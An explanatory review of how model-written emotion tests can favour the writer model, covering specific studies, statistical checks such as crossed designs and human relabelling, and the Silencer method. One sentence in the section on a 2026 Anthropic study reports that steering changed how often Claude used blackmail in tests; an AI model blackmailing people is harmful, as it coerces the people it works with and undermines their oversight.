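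Llama's score of 41.7% must come from a different set of scenarios than the three that people judged, because on three scenarios it could only have scored 0%, 33.3%, 66.7% or 100%. GPT-4o wrote 60 scenarios for the three surprise words, and Llama apparently judged all of them, since 25 correct out of 60 is 41.7%.

With only three scenarios, one bad one can change the result. If 85% of people recognised surprise in two of them and nobody did in the third, the average would be about 57%. People also chose from six words, whereas Llama could answer with any of the 135, which the researchers then grouped. Physics of AI gives Llama's accuracy on surprise without a persona as 70% (42 out of 60), so Llama did better than people if that figure is correct.

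Okawa and colleagues warn that GPT-4o may have written fear-like scenarios for "surprise". That would produce the mistake Llama made most often, and it would also explain why people did poorly. A small panel of readers could test this explanation by labeling all sixty scenarios.

Okawa and colleagues also used the same sixty scenarios to compare two versions of Mistral-7B, a small model. One version had received further training on negotiation and persuasion by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful behaviour. It recognised surprise in 20 of the 60 scenarios (33.3%), and the original did so in 12 (20.0%). This seems to support the researchers' prediction that the trained version would do better. They reasoned that both surprise and reinforcement learning involve a mismatch between what was expected and what happened.

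The difference is statistically significant (*p* = 0.011), and the reported test statistic of 6.40 implies that after training the model got nine scenarios right that it had previously missed, and missed one that it had previously got right. But surprise was one of six emotions tested, and correcting for six comparisons would raise the *p*-value to about 0.07. The trained model may also just answer "surprise" more often. If the scenarios actually resemble fear, its higher score would mean that its use of "surprise" had moved closer to GPT-4o's and further from the ordinary one.

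An earlier workshop version of the study, *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Representations in Large Language Models*, also took its answer key from a model. One model tried to sell something to another, and the seller's predictions of the buyer's emotions were scored against the emotions the buyer reported. According to Physics of AI, better predictions went with higher prices, and GPT-4o sold an acorn for $50 in one conversation. A seller that shares the buyer's habits could score well because of that similarity, which would also help it persuade the buyer.

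### Which claims the extra checks cover

Okawa and colleagues added three checks to show that their results don't depend on one set of choices. All three concern the trees.

The most useful check replaces GPT-4o's sentences with GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments that people wrote and labelled. The trees still grouped related emotions together, and Llama 70B's tree was deeper and more detailed than Llama 8B's. This is good evidence that the growth between those two sizes isn't an artefact of GPT-4o's writing. The check doesn't cover the 405-billion-parameter model, on which all the main persona results depend.

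This check doesn't use the human labels in GoEmotions, because the method uses only the model's probabilities. The researchers report only trees, but they could also have used the labels to test whether Llama's accuracy still varied by persona when the correct answers came from people.

Okawa and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1 distilled models, which DeepSeek made by training existing models on the outputs of its R1 model. These also produced trees, which they take as evidence that the structure isn't limited to the Llama family. Whether it supports that conclusion depends on which versions they used, because two of the six distilled models are built on Llama and the other four on Alibaba's Qwen, according to *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025). All the models tested read sentences written by GPT-4o, so this check can't show whether the results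 depend on which model wrote the sentences.

Finally, the researchers changed "The emotion in this sentence is" to "The sentiment in this sentence is". Similar emotions still grouped together, and the larger model again had the deeper tree. They did not vary the prompt that told GPT-4o what to write.

| Claim | What GPT-4o supplies | Checks that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Larger models have larger trees | Sentences | GoEmotions and prompt wording, for 8B and 70B |
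| Trees are not specific to Llama | Sentences | DeepSeek, if the versions are built on Qwen |
| Llama finds the right group 87.1% of the time | Scenarios and key | None |
| Personas change Llama's answers | Scenarios | None |
| Some personas make Llama less accurate | Scenarios and key | The human study, for a few groups |
| Llama is worse than people at surprise | Scenarios and key | None |

The claims that depend most on GPT-4o therefore have the least support from other sources. The human study is only a partial exception, because it uses GPT-4o's scenarios and scores people against GPT-4o's labels.

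### Looking for emotions inside a model

Researchers also use generated stories to find out how a model represents emotions internally. A model processes text in a series of steps called layers, which produce long lists of numbers called activations. To find the pattern for fear, researchers can average the activations over many stories about fear and subtract the average over stories about other emotions. The result is an emotion vector. Adding this vector to the activations while the model writes, called steering, should make the text more fearful.

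An emotion vector can reflect the writer model's habits as well as the emotion. If nervous characters keep wiping their palms on their jeans, the vector for nervousness may partly represent palms and jeans. Barenholtz showed that the emotion in such stories can often be identified from the vocabulary, even without the word order, so a vector that separates the emotions well may do so in large part because of vocabulary.

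Wang and colleagues used a design that avoids most of this problem. They gave Llama 3.2 3B everyday situations and outcomes written by GPT-4o-mini, and told it to reply to each one in anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise and disgust. For each situation, they subtracted the average activations over the six replies from each reply's activations. All six replies share the same situation, so whatever GPT-4o-mini put into it largely cancels out.

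The researchers relied on GPT-4o-mini more as a judge of whether each reply expressed the right emotion, and they checked its decisions by hand. They also had it write a second set of situations for testing, by the same procedure as the first, because using one set both to find the patterns and to evaluate them would create what they call a "judge–player overlap". Testing on the second set shows that the patterns work for other situations, but not that they work for text in another style.

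Llama again did worst on surprise. Steering made its replies express surprise 67.71% of the time, compared with 93% or more for each of the other five emotions. A method that changed only selected parts of the model raised this to 100%. With Qwen2.5-7B, steering worked more than 92% of the time for surprise and happiness, but less than 5% of the time for the other four emotions. These results concern expressing emotions, not recognising them, but they are a reason to doubt that surprise is hard for language models in general.

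### When a model reads its own stories

In Anthropic's 2026 study of emotion concepts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the stories and the researchers recorded its activations as it read them. The 171 emotion vectors differed mainly in valence, or how pleasant the emotion is, and then roughly in arousal, or how excited or calm it is. The correlations with human ratings were 0.81 and 0.66 respectively. Steering with the vectors also changed Claude's behaviour, including how often it used blackmail in tests.

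A vector might look clearer, or more human, when the model reads stories that match its own habits. van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, tested something close to this. Two small models, Apertus-8B and Google's Gemma 4 E4B, each wrote nine stories for each of the same 171 emotions, and each then read both sets. The table gives the highest correlation with human ratings in any layer:

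| Reader | Valence, Apertus's stories | Valence, Gemma's stories | Arousal, Apertus's stories | Arousal, Gemma's stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| Gemma | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.43 |

Neither model had an advantage on its own stories. The average for valence was 0.775 whether the models read their own stories or each other's. For arousal, it was 0.32 on their own stories and 0.33 on each other's. Both models did better on Gemma's stories, especially for arousal. Van der Ben and colleagues suspect that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity and contain more bodily signs of excitement, but they did not check this.

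Without the exchange of stories, Gemma would have appeared to represent arousal far better than Apertus, because the arousal correlation is 0.43 for Gemma and 0.21 for Apertus when each model is tested on its own stories. On the same stories, the two correlations are almost equal, so the gap came from differences in how the stories were written.

This is only one pair of models, and a correlation with human ratings doesn't test whether a model can name the emotion in a scenario. Taking the highest value from 30 or 40 layers also inflates all the figures somewhat. And because models wrote both sets of stories from the same prompt, a pattern common to Apertus's and Gemma's stories would raise all the correlations without giving either model a visible advantage. Van der Ben and colleagues say that stories from a source independent of any model would be a stronger control.

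Using a different writer model, as *Reading Between The Lines* (2026) does, doesn't provide that control. In that study, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,875 stories about 23 emotions, and the researchers derived emotion vectors from Llama 3.1 8B's activations as it read them. Llama didn't read its own writing, but every vector depends on how Claude portrayed the emotion. If Claude's stories for an emotion are all equally intense, for example, Llama's vectors may make arousal look less important than it is.

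## Checks that expose or reduce the bias

Each check on a model-written test catches a particular fault. For example, human readers can find wrong answers in the answer key, but they won't show that a scoring formula counts twenty versions of one story as twenty separate pieces of evidence.

| Fault | Check | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong keys | People label the scenarios without seeing the intended emotion | Readers' time | A narrow or easy choice of scenarios |
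| Habits that the writer and tested models share | Several models write tests, and every model takes every test | More model runs | Habits common to all the models |
| Familiar style | Another model or a person rewords the scenarios | Rewording and rechecking | Familiar situations |
| Words that give the emotion away | Models answer with the scenario removed or some words masked | Masking and more model runs | Stereotyped events |
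| Too few different stories | Researchers compute errors by story | Grouping the scenarios | Everything except false precision |

### Finding wrong keys with human readers

Having human readers relabel the scenarios is probably the most valuable check, because wrong answer keys caused most of the self-bias in mathematics and language understanding. The readers see each scenario and the answer options, but not the emotion the researchers asked the writer model to portray. The researchers then compare the readers' majority label with the answer key.

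Hiding the key matters because readers may accept an answer they would not have chosen themselves. For example, a reader shown the key "surprise" for the scenario about Joran and the stranger's coat may well approve it, since anyone would be surprised to find that coat in their flat. But if the same reader had to choose between surprise and fear, they would probably choose fear.

The human audit by Zheng and colleagues suggests that people who review finished items agree on few of the flaws they find. At least one of the two raters saw a fatal flaw in five of the 146 items, but the published agreement rate implies that they agreed on only one of the five.

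Five readers per scenario make a reasonable first panel. If 60% of readers would choose one emotion and the rest would split evenly between two others, five readers will all agree only 8% of the time, compared with 23% for three readers. The researchers can then add fifteen more readers for the scenarios that divide the first five. At half a minute per judgement, the first round takes about eight hours of reading for 200 scenarios.

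Labelling a random sample takes less work and still shows how bad the problem could be. If the majority label differs from the key in 8 of 100 scenarios, the share of wrong keys in the whole test is probably between 4% and 15%. If it differs in none, the share is probably below about 3%, in which case wrong keys can change the gap between two models by no more than about 6 points. However, labelling a sample doesn't correct wrong keys outside it.

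Researchers also have to decide how to handle contested scenarios. Dropping them can remove restrained ones like Teodor's, and scoring against the distribution of answers takes about twenty readers per scenario. A sensible compromise is to report the score both with and without the contested scenarios, so that others can see how much the choice affects it.

Readers recruited online may paste the scenarios into a chatbot. That would put a model's answers back into the answer key and make the readers appear to agree more than they do.

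### Crossing writer models and tested models

In a fully crossed design, several models write tests and every model takes every test. Here is a hypothetical example with two models:

| | A's items | B's items |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 82 | 74 |
| Model B | 76 | 78 |

Model A leads by 6 points on its own items, and model B leads by 4 on its own. To measure the bias, take the difference between A's two scores and subtract the difference between B's:

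(82 − 74) − (76 − 78) = 10.

Statisticians call this the interaction, and differences in difficulty cancel out of it. If A's items were 5 points easier for everyone, both scores in that column would rise by 5 and the interaction would still be 10. Differences in ability cancel in the same way.

If the 10 points are divided equally, each model gains 5 points on its own items. Without that advantage, A would score 77 on its own items and 74 on B's, while B would score 76 on A's items and 73 on its own. A would lead by 1 point on both tests, and A's items would be 3 points easier than B's.

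The equal division is an assumption, because the four scores determine only the sum of the two advantages, not how it is divided. If A had the whole 10-point advantage, its score on its own items would be 72 without it, and B would be the better model by 4 points on both tests. If B had the whole advantage, A would be better by 6 points on both.

A third model, C, can help separate self-bias from item difficulty if C is no more similar to A than to B. Suppose A scores 8 points higher on its own items than on B's, and B scores 2 points higher on its own items than on A's. If C scores 70 on A's items and 67 on B's, this suggests that A's items are 3 points easier. Subtracting those 3 points from A's 8-point rise leaves 5 points of self-bias. B's self-bias is also 5 points, because B rose 2 points on items that were 3 points harder. If C had instead scored 70 on A's items and 72 on B's, A's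 self-bias would be 10 points and B's would be zero.

Measuring the interaction precisely takes many items, because it combines the random errors of four scores. With 200 unrelated items per test and a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' results on the same items, the margin of error is about 8 points, so the 10 points in the example would only just exceed it. Halving the margin takes four times as many items, which is feasible when a model writes them and the answer keys come with the scenarios.

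A version that takes less work is to replace the writer model once and see which scores change. In *DoGMaTiQ*, Li and colleagues had models write the questions that a good report on a news topic should answer, then used those questions to rank 59 systems that produce such reports. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the questions, the ranking had a correlation of 0.899 with the ranking from human-written questions, but the correlation was only 0.465 with Llama 3.3 70B as the writer. Ten of the systems used a report generator that ran on Llama and planned its reports around similar questions, and these ten scored far too high on Llama's questions.

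The researchers expect that the same generator running on Claude would have scored too high on Claude's questions, so the replacement exposed the problem but did not show that Claude's questions are neutral. Llama's questions were also less tailored to what the user had asked for, so weaker writing may explain some of the drop.

#### Why the crossed design still needs human-written items

Like difficulty, a habit that all the models share cancels out of the interaction. Suppose that A and B both write scenes like Joran's for "surprise", and both answer "surprise" for such scenes. This might raise all four scores by 6 points, but the interaction would still be 10.

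A human-written comparison set can reveal habits that the tested models share with the model that wrote the items, but the tested models could also score lower on it because its items are harder. Having people take both sets helps separate these explanations. If the models average 75 on the model-written items and 68 on the human-written ones, while people score 80 and 78, the human-written items are 2 points harder for people and 7 points harder for the models. The other 5 points probably come from something else, such as shared habits or words that give the emotion away. This is a rough estimate, because items that are hard for people are not always hard for models.

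The human-written items should be new, because models may have memorized the STEU's answers. Existing human-written text can still help when a study doesn't need an answer key, as when Okawa and colleagues replaced GPT-4o's sentences with Reddit comments.

### Rewording the scenarios

Researchers can have a person or another model reword the scenarios, then give the tested models both versions. If a tested model does well because the writer model's style is familiar, its advantage should shrink on the reworded scenarios.

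Outside emotion research, rewording questions has reduced the bias only slightly. Yuan and colleagues asked randomly chosen models to reword one another's questions, and the average self-bias fell from 0.121 to 0.107 in mathematics and from 0.080 to 0.076 in language understanding. It did not fall in commonsense reasoning. A large drop on an emotion test would therefore be surprising, and researchers who found one should check whether the rewording had changed the emotion in the scenarios.

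Rewording a scenario can easily change how clearly it shows an emotion. A model might turn "peeled the whole sack" into "nervously peeled some potatoes", which states outright what the character's behaviour had only implied, so people should label at least a sample of the new versions. Xu and colleagues warn that a model that rewords the texts may also add its own bias. A useful control is to have the model that wrote the scenarios reword them too. If a related model's score falls only when an unrelated model does the rewording, the change in style is the likely cause. If it falls equally in both cases, the rewording itself probably made the items harder.

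Even a perfect rewording doesn't change the situation. Joran still comes home to find a stranger's coat, and a model that associates this scene with surprise can still give the wrong answer that the answer key marks as correct.

### Removing the scenario or masking its words

A simple check for whether the options give away the answer is to delete the scenario and leave only the question and the options. With five options and no scenario, a model should score about 20%. If it scores 40%, something about the options reveals the correct answer. For instance, the writer model may use "relief" often as a correct answer and rarely as a wrong one. This check requires one extra run per tested model.

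Gwiazda, Cai and colleagues use a weaker form of this check in *TimeSeriesExamAgent* (2026), a method for writing questions about measurements over time, such as heart traces and share prices. They ask a model whether a test-taker would need the measurements to answer each question. Removing the measurements and scoring the answers would be more reliable, because a model may not notice what gives an answer away.

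Giveaways inside a scenario take more work to find. In Priya's case, a researcher could mask the pounding heart and shaking hands and leave the footsteps:

> Walking to her car late at night, Priya heard footsteps behind her. She dropped her keys.

The opposite version keeps the description of Priya's heart and hands but removes the footsteps. If a model answers "fear" just as often without the footsteps, the item doesn't test whether the model can work out what they mean to Priya.

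People also use a pounding heart as evidence of emotion, so a lower score after masking doesn't prove a fault. The researchers should therefore give the masked versions to people too. If people's score falls from 90% to 80% and the model's falls from 92% to 60%, the model relied on the masked words much more than people did.

An easier check is to run the test on a program that ignores word order, such as Barenholtz's averaged word vectors. If the program does nearly as well as the tested models, the test provides little evidence about whether those models understand situations. But neither masking nor word vectors will detect a stereotyped event. For example, footsteps behind a woman at night suggest fear to anyone who has read many stories, even if the text contains no emotional words.

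### Computing errors by story

Researchers can allow for related items by comparing two models story by story.

Suppose two models answer eight items on each of ten stories. Model A's lead over model B, in items per story, is 3, 2, 0, 0, −1, 4, 0, 1, −1 and 2. Its total lead is 10 out of 80 items, or 12.5 percentage points.

To calculate the margin by item, the researchers also need to know on which items the models differed. Suppose only A was right on 14 items and only B was right on 4. The margin is then about 10 points, and A's lead looks statistically significant. If the researchers calculate the margin by story instead, they have only ten results, with A ahead by an average of 1 item per story and a standard deviation of 1.7. The margin is then about 15 points, so the lead could be due to chance.

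This calculation takes no extra work when the scenarios come from a template. When they are freely written, somebody has to group the ones with the same plot, and two people may group them differently. The researchers can at least group scenarios that came from the same prompt and topic.

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

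### The Silencer method

The most complete attempt to remove self-bias is Silencer, which Yuan and colleagues developed after measuring the bias in mathematics and language understanding. It needs several writer models and works in four steps:

1. Each model lists features that the questions could vary in, such as topic. Every model then sees all the lists, merges the best features into its own list and writes questions from it.
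2. A model chosen at random from the group rewords each question.
3. All the models answer each question. The model that wrote it reads their answers and reasoning, then keeps or changes its key.
4. The researchers combine the models' tests and give more weight to those that seem less biased.

The weights in the last step can't come from a human-made test, because the method is for situations where none exists. They come from agreement between the tests. At first, every test has the same weight. Let *xᵢⱼ* be model *i*'s score on test *j*, relative to other models, and let *αⱼ* be the weight of test *j*. Model *i*'s combined score is

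*x̄ᵢ* = Σⱼ *αⱼ* *xᵢⱼ*.

For each test, the researchers calculate the correlation between the models' scores on that test and their combined scores. They set negative correlations to zero and scale the rest to add up to 1, which gives the new weights. The new weights change the combined scores, so the researchers repeat the calculation until the weights settle. If the final correlations for three tests are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the weights are 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, and a combined test of 200 questions takes 90, 80 and 30 questions from the three tests.

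Yuan and colleagues tried two other ways to set the weights, one based on each model's estimated self-bias and one on its accuracy. Agreement between tests correlated best with the true self-bias, at 0.861, compared with 0.530 for estimated self-bias and 0.343 for accuracy.

#### Which step does the work

On average across three subjects and two ways of writing questions, Silencer reduced self-bias from 0.113 to about 0.01. The correlation between models' scores on the generated tests and on human-made ones rose from 0.655 to 0.833. The next table shows the results for the main way of writing questions as the steps are added one group at a time. Each cell gives the self-bias, then the correlation with the human-made test.

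| Version | Mathematics | Language understanding | Commonsense reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.121, 0.79 | 0.080, 0.68 | 0.110, 0.65 |
| Steps 1 to 3 | 0.100, 0.84 | 0.052, 0.71 | 0.093, 0.66 |
| Steps 1 to 3, then an equal mix of tests | 0.022, 0.92 | 0.008, 0.80 | 0.018, 0.78 |
| All four steps, with weights | 0.014, 0.94 | 0.001, 0.83 | 0.005, 0.81 |

Mixing the tests reduces the bias by far the most, mainly because each model's own questions become a smaller share of the test. If five models contribute equally, only a fifth of the questions are a model's own, so a bias of 0.100 should fall to about 0.020. The measured bias in mathematics was 0.022. The models probably still do better on their own questions.

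Weighting the tests reduces self-bias only slightly when there are few writer models. With three writers, the self-bias was 0.031 for an equal mix and 0.030 for a weighted one. With seven, it was 0.008 for the equal mix and 0.005 for the weighted one. A researcher with three writer models can therefore mix the tests equally.

Silencer uses about 30% more tokens than the ordinary method, but this costs little compared with paying readers. Researchers who use it also don't have to decide which writer model to trust.

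#### Would it work for emotion?

Mixing tests from several writers should help with emotion too, because it dilutes each writer's bias whatever the subject. Correcting the answer keys is less certain to help. In mathematics, a model that sees another model's correct solution can recognise its own mistake. Even there, the share of keys that OpenAI's o3-mini judged correct rose only from 87.7% to 89.2%, and for Gemini 2.0 Flash it fell slightly.

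When the question is about an emotion, the other models' reasoning may repeat the same bias. If six of seven models label Joran as surprised, the seventh may change a correct answer key from "fear" to "surprise".

The weights have the same weakness, because a test gets more weight when it ranks models as the other tests do. A test that labels surprise correctly but differently from the others could therefore lose weight to tests that share a mistake. Silencer's good results show that this wasn't a serious problem in the three subjects Yuan and colleagues studied, but none of those was emotion recognition, where a correct answer is harder to establish. The safest adaptation would keep the mixing and have people set the answer keys.

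A correlation of 0.833 should also be interpreted cautiously, because a test can produce a high correlation merely by separating strong models from weak ones. Li and colleagues cite an example from search evaluation in which the rank correlation between automatic and human judgments was 0.89 across 75 systems but only 0.51 among the best 20. An emotion test could likewise correctly rank a small model below a leading one and still order the leading models wrongly.

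### Selecting more varied scenarios

Xu and colleagues tried to reduce the bias by discarding texts that resembled the writer model's other texts. They had each model write 200 texts in Bemba and 200 in Aymara. For each text, they averaged its similarity to the five most similar texts by the same model, measuring similarity by shared strings of characters. They then compared the 50 least similar texts in each language with the 50 most similar and with a random 50.

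The figures below show the bias from writing alone, measured in ranks. A negative number means a model ranked better on its own texts.

| Texts | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar | −0.240 | −0.296 | −0.205 |
| Random | −0.207 | −0.240 | −0.053 |
| Least similar | −0.170 | −0.195 | 0.045 |

The bias was smaller in the more varied texts for all three models. Compared with a random selection, however, the filter removed only about a fifth of the bias for Gemini and GPT-4.1, and Claude had little bias to remove. In these figures, the change from the most to the least similar texts is largest for Claude, although Xu and colleagues describe the reduction as more modest for that model.

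When the writer model also judged the translations, the filter significantly reduced the bias for Gemini and Claude but not for GPT-4.1. Varied texts don't stop a judge model from favouring its own answers.

The filter requires four times as many texts as the final test will contain. Short scenarios are easy to generate in that quantity, but the benefit may be small in English, where the models' texts are already varied. Counting shared characters would also detect two scenarios in which nervous people "wiped their palms on their jeans" more easily than two that express the same nervousness in different words. An emotion researcher should therefore compare plots as well, and should read the scenarios that the filter keeps, because some may differ from the others only because they make no sense.

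### When leading models agree with the key

Some checks look independent because they use several models from different companies. *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* relies on such checks for its reference answers. GPT-5 Mini wrote the questions and reference answers, seven models answered the questions, and three judge models scored those answers against the references on a scale from 1 to 5.

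The researchers argue that the writer, the tested models and the judges "share no training pipeline". But OpenAI made the writer model, one of the judges (GPT-4.1 Mini) and the tested model that came first, GPT-5, with 4.48. Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1 followed with 4.31 and 4.30. The other two judges came from Anthropic and Mistral, which also made models that were tested.

All three judges ranked the models in the same order, so favouritism by the OpenAI judge alone can't have put GPT-5 first. But all three saw GPT-5 Mini's reference answers and might have rewarded GPT-5 for resembling them. Researchers could test this directly by having Claude write new reference answers for a few hundred questions.

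The main evidence for the references is that the three leading models' answers tended to match them. All three models scored at least 4 on 68.8% of the questions, which the researchers take as a sign that the references for those questions are sound. All three scored 3 or less on only 1.7%, and the researchers treat this figure as an upper limit on the share of invented or false references.

This limit is too optimistic because it leaves out the nearly 30% of questions on which the leading models neither all did well nor all did badly. It also misses any false reference that all three models repeat. The check is still useful in engineering, where many answers follow from a calculation and a leading model can recognise a mistake.

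Such agreement would be weaker evidence on an emotion test, because no calculation can determine what Joran feels. ERI includes a plan for experts to check a sample of the references. Ordinary readers could do the same for an emotion test.

### When different models have different roles

Gwiazda and colleagues more carefully separated the model that wrote the questions from the models they tested. They used Claude Sonnet 4 to write the question templates and tested no Anthropic models, which rules out a direct advantage for the writer model and its family.

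The verifier, a model that approves or rejects templates, is also limited to checking whether a question is relevant, requires the measurements and is free of ambiguity. It doesn't work out the answers, so it can't replace a correct key with its own mistake, but it can't find a wrong key that looks reasonable either.

The answer keys come from a calculation on real data or from labels in the data. For a heart trace, the key might be a diagnosis already on record. But in a published example about share prices, Claude also chose the rule for the calculation. It wrote a formula for the strength of a trend and counted a score of at least 0.7 as strong if the price also moved in the same direction often enough. The program applies this rule without error, but a different writer model might have chosen a different cutoff. An emotion test that computes its keys from appraisals has a similar weakness.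 The program can apply the theory perfectly and still produce keys that most readers disagree with, as Gandhi and colleagues found.

GPT-4o suggested the concepts for the questions and served as the verifier. GPT-4o and its smaller version also answered trial questions, and the researchers discarded any template on which the smaller model did better. They then tested GPT-4o and two other OpenAI models, o3-mini and GPT-5.

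Gwiazda and colleagues' claim that this filter doesn't affect other models' performance or ranking seems too strong. Removing questions can change any model's score, and this filter favours the kinds of questions that GPT-4o answers better than its smaller version does. The results show no sign of a large advantage for GPT-4o, which came fifth of the six tested models with 44.0%. But even a small effect could matter when comparing the top two models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were half a point apart.

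The researchers also replaced Claude with DeepSeek V3.2 as the writer, and a panel of judge models rated the two sets of questions about equally good. This shows that the method doesn't depend on Claude to produce well-formed questions. The comparison doesn't measure self-bias, because two equally well-written tests can favour different models. To measure it, the researchers would have had to run the tested models on both sets.

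### What to report, and where to start

Readers of a study can judge the risk of circular results only if they know how the researchers made the test. A short report should give:

- the writer model's name and exact version, with the temperature
- the full prompts, including any for revising or rejecting scenarios
- who set the key, and whether they saw the intended label
- known relations between the writer, tested and judge models, including shared developers and training on one another's outputs
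- the number of human readers per scenario, how often their majority label matched the key, and how many scenarios the researchers dropped
- every model's score on human-written items, and whether those items were already online

The last item is not common practice. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 35.2% were compared with another benchmark of a similar ability, and 32.4% with a human baseline.

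A researcher with a small budget can still cover the main faults:

1. Have two models from different developers write 400 scenarios each, and give all 800 to every tested model. Include at least one tested model with no known relation to either writer.
2. Run the test again with the scenarios removed.
3. Have five people label a random 100 scenarios without seeing the keys, which takes about four hours of reading in total.
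4. Ask colleagues to write 50 new scenarios, and have the same people label them.
5. Compute the errors by story, or by topic if the scenarios don't share stories.

If the scenarios are really different from one another, the crossed comparison can detect an average self-bias of about 3 points per model. The 50 human-written scenarios can reveal a large drop in performance but not a modest one, because a score of 70% on them has a margin of error of about 13 points. If the budget covers only one check that involves people, it should be the labelling, because it tests the keys directly and shows how much wrong keys could distort the results.
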